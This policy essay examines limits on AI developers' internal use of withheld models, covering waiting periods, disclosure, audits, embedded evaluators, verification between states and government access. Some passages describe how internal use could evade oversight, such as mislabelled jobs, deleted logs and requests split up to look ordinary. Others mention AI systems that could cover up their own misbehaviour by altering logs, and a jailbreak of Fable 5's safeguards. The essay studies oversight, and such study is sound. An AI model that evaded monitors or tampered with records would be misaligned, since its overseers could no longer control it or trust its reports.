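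The risk of falling behind competitors is a more serious objection to a voluntary wait. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". If Google immediately uses each new model to help build the next, a wait by Anthropic may mainly change which company leads. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories and that do little harm if automated research matters less than people fear. A legally required wait meets both conditions fairly well. However, Fist and colleagues would act only after automated research passed a defined danger threshold, and they are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

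Supporters of stricter limits think the proposed waits are far too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI called them "too fast", according to Common Dreams.

The worked example supports him. When the speed rises from 2 to 10, a 90-day wait lengthens the research for the next generation from 36 days to 108. At the old speed it would have taken 180 days, so progress is still two-thirds faster than before. To keep the old pace, the wait would have to last 180 days, long enough for the old model to do all the work. Amodei's proposed agency could extend the wait that far, but only if it recognised the jump in speed before the first 90 days ended.

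### Whether Chinese developers would wait

An American waiting period would not bind Chinese companies. Hot Air says this makes it impossible to slow the frontier, and that Chinese laboratories have published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month this year. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index benchmark. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards recursive self-improvement.

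According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months, while thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei's estimate. Rankings of public models can understate the lead, because American companies have better models that they haven't released.

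The formula gives a rough idea of how fast a wait would use up this lead. If a 90-day wait sets developers back 22.5 days per generation, a lead of four to eight months would last five to ten generations, assuming Chinese developers kept to their own pace. At 72 days per generation, it would be gone after two to four. The objection is therefore strongest when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is the situation Amodei designed the rule for.

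Chinese developers might slow down too, however. The AI Futures Project says that much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. It estimates that if American companies stopped entirely, China would need about a year to catch up. This argument is weaker for a waiting period than for a full stop, because American companies would keep releasing models for others to copy. The group also argues that American companies can't yet protect their weights from a foreign government, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. If American companies used the wait to improve security, they might end up further ahead.

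China could also adopt similar rules. According to Hot Air, its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so at least some officials share the concern. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman responded by warning of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

The nine-month version is the hardest to defend against this objection, because nine months is longer than the AI Futures Project's own estimate of the American lead, which is four to eight months. If that estimate is right and Chinese developers use each new model immediately, they would be doing research with better models than American companies were allowed to use. The group answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The government would have to recognise this in time, even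 though Chinese companies can also keep their best models in house.

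## How outsiders could observe internal use

Nobody can enforce a waiting period, or any other limit on internal use, without learning what happens inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use leaves none of the public traces of a release. In the opening case, the engineers run the model overnight on the company's own chips. The data centre might draw just as much power if the model were taking safety tests, so outsiders who measured only power use might not be able to tell the difference.

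Outsiders could learn about a developer's internal use of its AI models from reports to a regulator, public disclosures, computing records, employees, auditors, and evaluators who work inside the company. These sources differ most in who decides what outsiders see.

### Reports to officials and the public

The quarterly summaries that the American state laws require cover only the risks that each company has assessed. But officials who receive summaries from several developers can compare them and ask why only one company mentions a particular danger.

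Public reports let many more people look for mistakes, but they arrive late. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A 14-day waiting period could begin and end within that delay. thezvi adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November.

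Even an honest company may not know what has happened on its own systems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. During those months, Anthropic could have told a regulator in good faith that the filter was working.

### What developers could disclose, and what it would cost

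The state laws let the company decide most of what goes in a report. In a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Charnock and colleagues try to be more specific by listing what a developer should disclose about any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. The list applies even if the public can also use the model, so a company could not stop reporting on a model's research work by releasing it.

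The table gives examples from the paper's four categories. Inference means running a trained model to get output from it.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Cost of revealing it | Ways to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of coding and AI research; the share of internal inference that runs on internal models | Competitors may learn of a new training run or the company's research strategy, and may put more chips into their own internal research | Tell auditors first and the public later; publish only rough figures |
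| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Competitors may copy working methods, and officials may object to how little people supervise the models | Publish a general summary and give the details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how staff have tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment | An attacker or a misaligned model may learn where the controls are weak | Redact the public version and send the full one through secure channels |
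| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report and handle incidents | Weak procedures embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining itself too closely | Let outsiders review the procedures in confidence |

The share of a company's inference that is used internally would help outsiders judge how far the company has automated its research, because a sharp rise suggests that internal models are doing more of that research. Charnock and colleagues propose measuring the share in operations, chip-hours or tokens, and averaging it over the month before publication. A company that knew when its next report was due could schedule its heaviest use for other months.

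Because disclosure has drawbacks, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies start by reporting four things: which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of their public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to their training pipeline a human expert reviews. These are sensible choices for a first report, since companies already publish some of this material, but none of them would reveal whether a particular model had helped design its successor during a waiting period. It would be more useful for that purpose to know how many internal deployments a company was running and how long each had lasted. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for this information but gave it lower priority.

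Under one proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Its proponents prefer a separate report to a section in each system card, because a card published with a release may leave out research unconnected to the released model. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify. They think developers still have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could confront a company with the written record if its claims proved false. That deterrent works only if someone eventually obtains evidence from another source.

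### Computing records and employees

Computing records are one source of evidence about internal use. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records which chips ran each job and for how long. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records, which the developer cannot edit. The records might show that a company's internal computing doubled in the week it finished a new model. They would not show what the model was working on, and a provider that does not look into its customers' data may not even know which model was running. A developer with its own data centres controls nearly all of these records, apart from its electricity supplier's.

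Employees can explain what a job was for. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and risk their careers despite any legal protection. California's protection covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an ordinary engineer who sees the withheld model at work on its successor. The company also decides how many employees know about a project. As models take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice a violation.

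### Outside audits and the White House Accord

An outside auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal evidence, but may depend on the company to supply it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, the unpublished evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which relied substantially on unpublished test suites, monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

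METR had more direct access for its Frontier Risk Report because the four companies let it test their internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said the redacted material was not important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so it did not cover what the companies did in April.

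Auditors can also test the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR reports that testers found new weaknesses in these systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside assessment as one of four layers of control. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

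The White House AI accord's controls apply "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so they can cover a model before its release. But the accord doesn't limit what companies may use a model for internally. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

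Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires them to tell the public or the government what they find.

### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and they are the third of his five principles for legislation. He writes that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. But the accord is considerably weaker because it does not specify how much an outside auditor may see.

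Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An evaluator may therefore hear about an experiment that nobody thought to include in a report, and then look for the evidence without requesting a particular document.

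METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can then explain publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it considers the removal justified.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. UA.News describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

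CNA and UA.News describe limits on what METR may publish, but neither lists systems that METR cannot see. If METR has the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, it presumably cannot see anything the company keeps from those teams. The phrase "broadly comparable" also leaves room for further exceptions. Readers see less than METR does because of redactions, such as those in its report on the speed of Anthropic's research. The exception for architecture could also matter for a waiting period, because details of a successor's design may be the best evidence that an earlier model contributed to it.

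Six people also cannot read everything that a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. The comparison is also weak because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

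John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic, and calls the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for. Krell also prefers it to having no evaluators, but he would treat it as a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. His concern about numbers is especially relevant to a waiting period, because evaluators would have to notice a few forbidden jobs among thousands of permitted ones.

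Embedding evaluators also creates a security risk, since attackers may be able to reach a developer's secrets through them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Auditing a 60-day ban

Suppose a law forbids a company to use a new model, Model K, for AI research for 60 days, from 1 March to 29 April. Staff may still test the model and use it for customer support. An auditor arrives on 10 May and has to decide whether anyone broke the ban.

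The auditor first has to determine which files count as Model K. If the company filed a hash of the weights when training ended, the auditor can look for a matching file in storage. But companies often compress a model before running it by rounding its weights to fewer digits, and a compressed or further trained copy would not match the hash. The auditor therefore needs a record of every file that staff derived from the original. To check that record, the auditor can repeat a conversion and see whether it produces the same file, or give two versions the same prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to each token.

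Access logs show which accounts loaded the weights and when. If the company deletes these logs after 30 days, those available on 10 May go back only to 10 April, so they cover the last 20 days of the ban and none of the first 40. Even complete logs would miss most users, because staff normally send requests to a server that has already loaded the model. The auditor therefore also needs the server's record of those requests. That record may be hard to interpret if several people share an account, and it won't show use of a copy of the model on a machine that keeps no logs.

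Job records show what ran on the company's chips, and the auditor can check whether they are complete by adding up the hours. With 10,000 chips, the company had

10,000 × 24 × 60 = 14.4 million chip-hours

available during the ban. If the records account for 13.7 million hours of work and another 0.4 million of repairs and idle time, 0.3 million hours are missing. That is only 2% of the total, but it equals about 208 chips running day and night throughout the ban. If a server with eight chips can run 20 copies of the model as agents, the missing hours could have kept 520 agents at work for the full 60 days.

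A complete set of job records would still depend on labels that staff choose. A research job with the label "evaluation" would look like permitted testing. The auditor can examine a sample of jobs, but a small random sample is likely to miss rare violations. If 20 of 40,000 jobs broke the ban, the chance that a sample of 400 would include at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

A sample of 4,000 would raise the chance to about 88% but take ten times the work. The auditor would do better to select jobs deliberately, for example by examining every "evaluation" the pre-training team started.

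Code history records each change to the company's software, with its date and author. The auditor would look for changes in March and April to the code that will train the next model. But if an engineer pasted in code from Model K, the history may list only the engineer as the author. Someone with the right permissions can also rewrite these records. And if an engineer asked Model K which of five experiments to run and then wrote the code by hand, the model's contribution would not appear in the history at all. Only a transcript of the conversation would show it, so the auditor also needs transcripts and interviews with staff.

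These records are much stronger evidence when combined. Suppose the scheduler lists a job on 18 March as an "evaluation". The server's log shows that the job used a compressed copy of Model K through the pre-training team's account, and the next morning that team added 1,200 lines to the successor's training code. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together the facts justify asking for the transcript. If the transcript contains the same 1,200 lines, the company almost certainly broke the ban.

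If the auditor finds no such match, they should report no evidence of forbidden use only if the records are complete. If 40 days of access logs are missing, the auditor can only report that it is impossible to tell. A law that treated both results as a pass would reward companies for deleting logs. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the failure to keep logs for an over-threshold model an offence in itself.

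A model that can break into well-defended networks might also be able to alter its developer's logs. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said companies should therefore treat the tools that record what models do as critical to security. As a precaution, a developer could send an auditor a hash of each day's logs, which would expose later changes but not events the logs had missed.

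### Verifying a limit between two states

Two governments that agree on a limit face the same difficulties in observing internal use, with less access and less trust. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries. A hotline carries only what each government chooses to report, so neither could use it to verify that the other is keeping to a limit.

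Suppose two states agree that neither will train a new model with more than 10^26 operations, and that neither will use its existing frontier models for AI research. Both may still use those models in business, medicine and government. Inspectors would have a fairly good chance of detecting a violation of the training limit, because a large training run needs so many chips. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the training takes

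10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts. Satellites can find buildings and cooling equipment on that scale, and inspectors can compare the number of chips on site with purchase and import records.

Inside a data centre, inspectors could try to classify workloads, that is, work out what kind of computing the chips are doing without reading the data. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and exchange updates at short, regular intervals. When chips serve users, small groups of them answer separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand. Inspectors could often tell these patterns apart by measuring network traffic, power and memory. They could also check a declared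 training run by repeating the training between two successive checkpoints, to see whether the declared code and data roughly reproduce the later one.

A determined state could make this harder by dividing the run among several smaller sites that exchange updates less often, which would be somewhat less efficient, or by training at a site it never declared. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, as it would for users.

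The limit on research is harder still to verify, because it depends on the purpose of the work. An agent designing a training method and an agent writing software for a hospital can use the same weights on the same kind of chip and produce text at the same rate, so their power use and network traffic would look alike. The forbidden work could also require few chips. If eight chips can run 20 agents, as in the audit example, 1,000 research agents would need only 400 chips. Those 400 would be little more than 1% of the number needed for the training run, and they could sit among many thousands that serve customers.

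Reading the agents' transcripts would help, but might not show what the work was for. A request for faster matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic operation in neural networks, could come from a weather service or from a team building the next model. A state could divide a research project into requests that each look ordinary and send them through several companies' accounts. Transcripts may also contain trade secrets, personal data and military plans, so few governments would let a rival's inspectors read them.

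The two states could instead install an automated classifier that reads the transcripts inside the data centre and reports only its labels. Both would have to trust the classifier, and it would probably raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million daily sessions are forbidden research, and the classifier correctly labels 99% of both forbidden and permitted sessions. It would catch 990 of the forbidden sessions but would also flag 99,990 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Repeated alarms from one site might still expose a large programme.

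Inspectors could also look for the experiments that AI research requires. Experiments take up much of a developer's research computing, so a sudden increase in small training runs at a frontier developer would be suspicious. But companies also do small training runs to adapt models for customers and to study safety. Even if inspectors proved that an experiment was AI research, they would have to find out whether a person or a forbidden model had designed it.

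The states could therefore choose limits that depend less on purpose. They could cap the number of chips each developer may use for experiments, or require developers to keep the weights of their most capable models in declared data centres with no connection to their research systems. Inspectors can count chips and trace network connections without judging anyone's intentions. Both rules would restrict some work the states want to allow, such as safety research on the newest models. Neither would stop a researcher from getting an idea from a model during permitted use and testing it elsewhere.

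## Government and partner use of models withheld from the public

A company that keeps a model from the public can still share it with some outsiders. Suppose the company in the opening case lets 50 large firms use its model to find weak points in their own networks, and also gives an intelligence agency access. The public still can't use the model, but many of its users now work outside the company. Whether the company has broken the ban on release depends on how the law defines release.

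### How Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as an "unreleased frontier model" that the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic would give access for defensive security work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners could use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service.

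By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. In October, it began moving Glasswing members into a wider programme with three tiers of access.

Mythos 5 came out after the April model, though some press accounts use its name for the earlier one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

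The evidence that US agencies used Mythos Preview is less direct. Anthropic's April announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with officials about the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using the model. One source said that use extended further within the Defense Department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). It is unclear how the NSA used the model, though other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems. The NSA's British counterparts have said publicly that they have access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)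 reported that the White House was discussing wider federal use.

### Whether partner use counts as release

Glasswing counts as a release if the term covers any access by outsiders, but not if it covers only access by the general public, as the table shows. California's SB 53 is closer to the first definition, although it doesn't ban releases.

| User of the model | Does SB 53 count it as deployment? | Would a ban on all outside access stop it? | Would a ban on general access stop it? |
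|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | No | No | No |
| A government laboratory testing it | No, if access is mainly for evaluation | Yes, unless the ban exempts testing | No |
| A partner securing its own software | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intelligence agency using it in operations | Probably | Yes | No |
| Any paying customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on all outside access would shut out defenders, but if the ban covered only general access, the developer could still sell the model to a thousand hand-picked banks. A separate rule for restricted release could avoid both results by requiring the developer to name the recipients, limit what they may do with the model and keep logs.

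Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos Preview for security work only. This limit matters because several partners, such as Google and Microsoft, build frontier models themselves. If a partner could also use a withheld model to design its own next model, a waiting period that bound only the original developer would achieve little.

Every new partner also adds a way for outsiders to get in. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an unauthorised person use the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 39% with 50 partners (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% with 200. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor. The summary alone is weak evidence, but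 contractors are a common way into large organisations.

### What the government exclusions leave out

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents.

The exclusion removes a risk from the developer's duties but does not exempt the model from the act. A developer that gives an agency a new model for practical work has probably deployed it to a third party, so it would still have to publish a transparency report. But its risk assessments need not consider how the agency might lawfully use the model. If the agency used it in a lawful operation that did $2 billion of damage to a foreign power grid, the act would not count that as a catastrophic risk.

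The word "lawful" should keep an illegal surveillance programme outside the exclusion, but a developer may not know that a programme is illegal until a court rules on it years later. The word "federal" leaves out state police forces and foreign governments. The exclusion probably doesn't cover the theft of a model from an agency either, since the danger then comes from the thief. The exclusion is hardest to apply when a developer's engineers run an in-house model for an agency. The developer could call this federal activity, while California could call it internal use by a contractor.

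SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

The EU AI Act has a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) preserves the member states' powers over national security and excludes systems that anyone markets, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion can therefore cover a private contractor as well as a ministry.

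The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and security uses mainly turns on whether a system is used exclusively for those purposes. Under Recital 24, a ministry's system that also helps ordinary police work falls under the Act. The exclusion also covers systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model commercially in the EU keeps its duties for the model even if an army builds a system on it. A model that a company builds for one defence ministry and never sells to anyone else would probably escape the Act, because the company could argue that it never placed the model on the market and that the matter belongs to national security.

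Constitutional limits on searches and the law of armed conflict still apply to the agencies, whatever tools they use. But these laws concern the search or the attack itself, so they do not replace testing the model beforehand.

### The government as evaluator

Before launching Glasswing, Anthropic briefed two US agencies on what Mythos Preview could do, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

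An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for this kind of testing. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can review cybersecurity and national security risks. The order expressly creates no requirement to obtain a licence or approval. The analysis also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

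A government can still order restrictions on a model after a voluntary review. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

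The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

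Most of this evidence comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, though it had some outside support. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the security expert who had organised an open letter against the order, Stamos said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but no "unbeatable cyber God". The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. When the Commerce Secretary announced on 30 June that the controls were ending, he referred to a much looser standard than a test score, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

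According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the government already has one way to restrict a developer's internal use without a new AI law. But the restriction depends on the engineer's nationality. In the opening case, a team of American engineers could have left the model working overnight as before.

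Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government approved it for selected US organisations, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

### The government as customer

The government, as a customer, wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of AI models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it bar a supplier's products from its own work and its contractors' work. President Trump separately told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

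Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations, each made under a different statute. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

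The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

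Seventeen former national security officials have asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. They warn that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

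The dispute matters beyond Anthropic because contracts provide many of the rules that legislation might. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) points to the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who studies how contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. When a company's terms are the main limit on an agency's use of a model, and the agency can exclude the company over those terms, the limit lasts only as long as the agency accepts it.

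The Pentagon can reply that voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of use, and that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. These are good reasons for public law, rather than a supplier, to decide what the military may do. They are weaker reasons for allowing "any lawful use", because legislators wrote much of surveillance law before models could read and summarise millions of intercepted messages.

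### Whether early access for the state makes people safer

The best argument for giving agencies a withheld model early is that they defend networks nobody else can examine. An outside security firm can't scan a classified military system, and government testers may know from intelligence work which attacks an enemy is planning. Early access is also most useful before similar models become widely available. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. In April, Stamos estimated that models with published weights would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

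A government agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials deliberate largely in secret. Officials would face the choice far more often with a model that finds thousands of flaws. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that Anthropic itself now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project.

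In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Government use fits that description at least as well as a company's research does. If only the developer and an intelligence agency have a model, a journalist investigating the agency's surveillance can't find out what the model can do. A capable model could also replace many of the analysts and officers who might otherwise object to an unlawful order, much as it could help a small group take power inside a company.

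Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of frontier AI regardless of the arguments, because the security risks are real. He fears the technology will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that spread some of the power. He notes in his August 2026 essay that the administration had just refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. Without the framework, outsiders can't compare how the government treats different companies.

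### Ball's case against nationalisation and licensing

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In it, he considers stronger state control of AI, including whether models this capable should stay with the government. He answers that they are both weapons and ordinary products. He argues that a country gains most from AI when companies throughout the economy can use it, so a government that kept the best models to itself would give up much of the benefit.

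He gives two practical objections to nationalising the frontier companies. Up to half of their research staff are foreign nationals, whom a secret government project might be unable to employ. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres that many of them already dislike. The June order supports the first objection, since even a temporary control risked cutting foreign researchers off from their own company's models.

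Ball also rejects a licensing body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would instead make disclosure a national requirement, fund CAISI to test for national security risks, and build up private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could inspect the largest developers.

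Ball's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but the events of June weaken his case against a licensing law. The government had no licensing body and still took a model away from every customer within hours. A statute could at least have required reasons and a deadline. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, asked for a process "grounded in technical facts". The inspectors Ball proposes would also check only what developers claim, so they could find a developer's records in order even if an agency had removed the model's safeguards after delivery.

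### Possible remedies

Legislative oversight would require the least change to existing institutions. In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees already receive secret reports on covert operations. Congress could require an agency to notify them before it first uses an over-threshold model, and to report the model's test results, which safeguards the agency has removed and what tasks the model will perform. The committees can restrict an agency's funds, which gives them influence over it. But they have few technical staff and, like California's officials, would depend on reports from the agencies they supervise.

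Auditors with security clearances could check those reports. METR's access at Anthropic does not give its evaluators the right to enter an agency's classified network. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, already have the clearances and could hire people able to test models. Congress would have to protect them, because the executive branch grants clearances and a president can dismiss inspectors general. An auditor who reports only to the agency's head is in much the same position as the auditors under the White House Accord, who report to the company's board.

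A third remedy would apply the same thresholds to government and private use. If a test showed that a model could break into well-defended networks, an agency using it would need the same containment, monitoring and logs as a company. Military and intelligence work might sometimes require an exception, for example to let the model attack a foreign network. A named official could grant one in writing, for a fixed period, and send a copy to the intelligence committees. Congress would have to pass this rule, because a state such as California generally can't regulate federal agencies.

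Equal thresholds would do more than notification or audits to prevent harm, because they would take effect before an agency used the model. They would also stop a company from avoiding the rules by moving risky work into a government contract. But they would hold the agency only to whatever rule applies to the company. The law in the opening case doesn't limit what the company's engineers do with the model, so an agency held to the same standard could also leave it running overnight.
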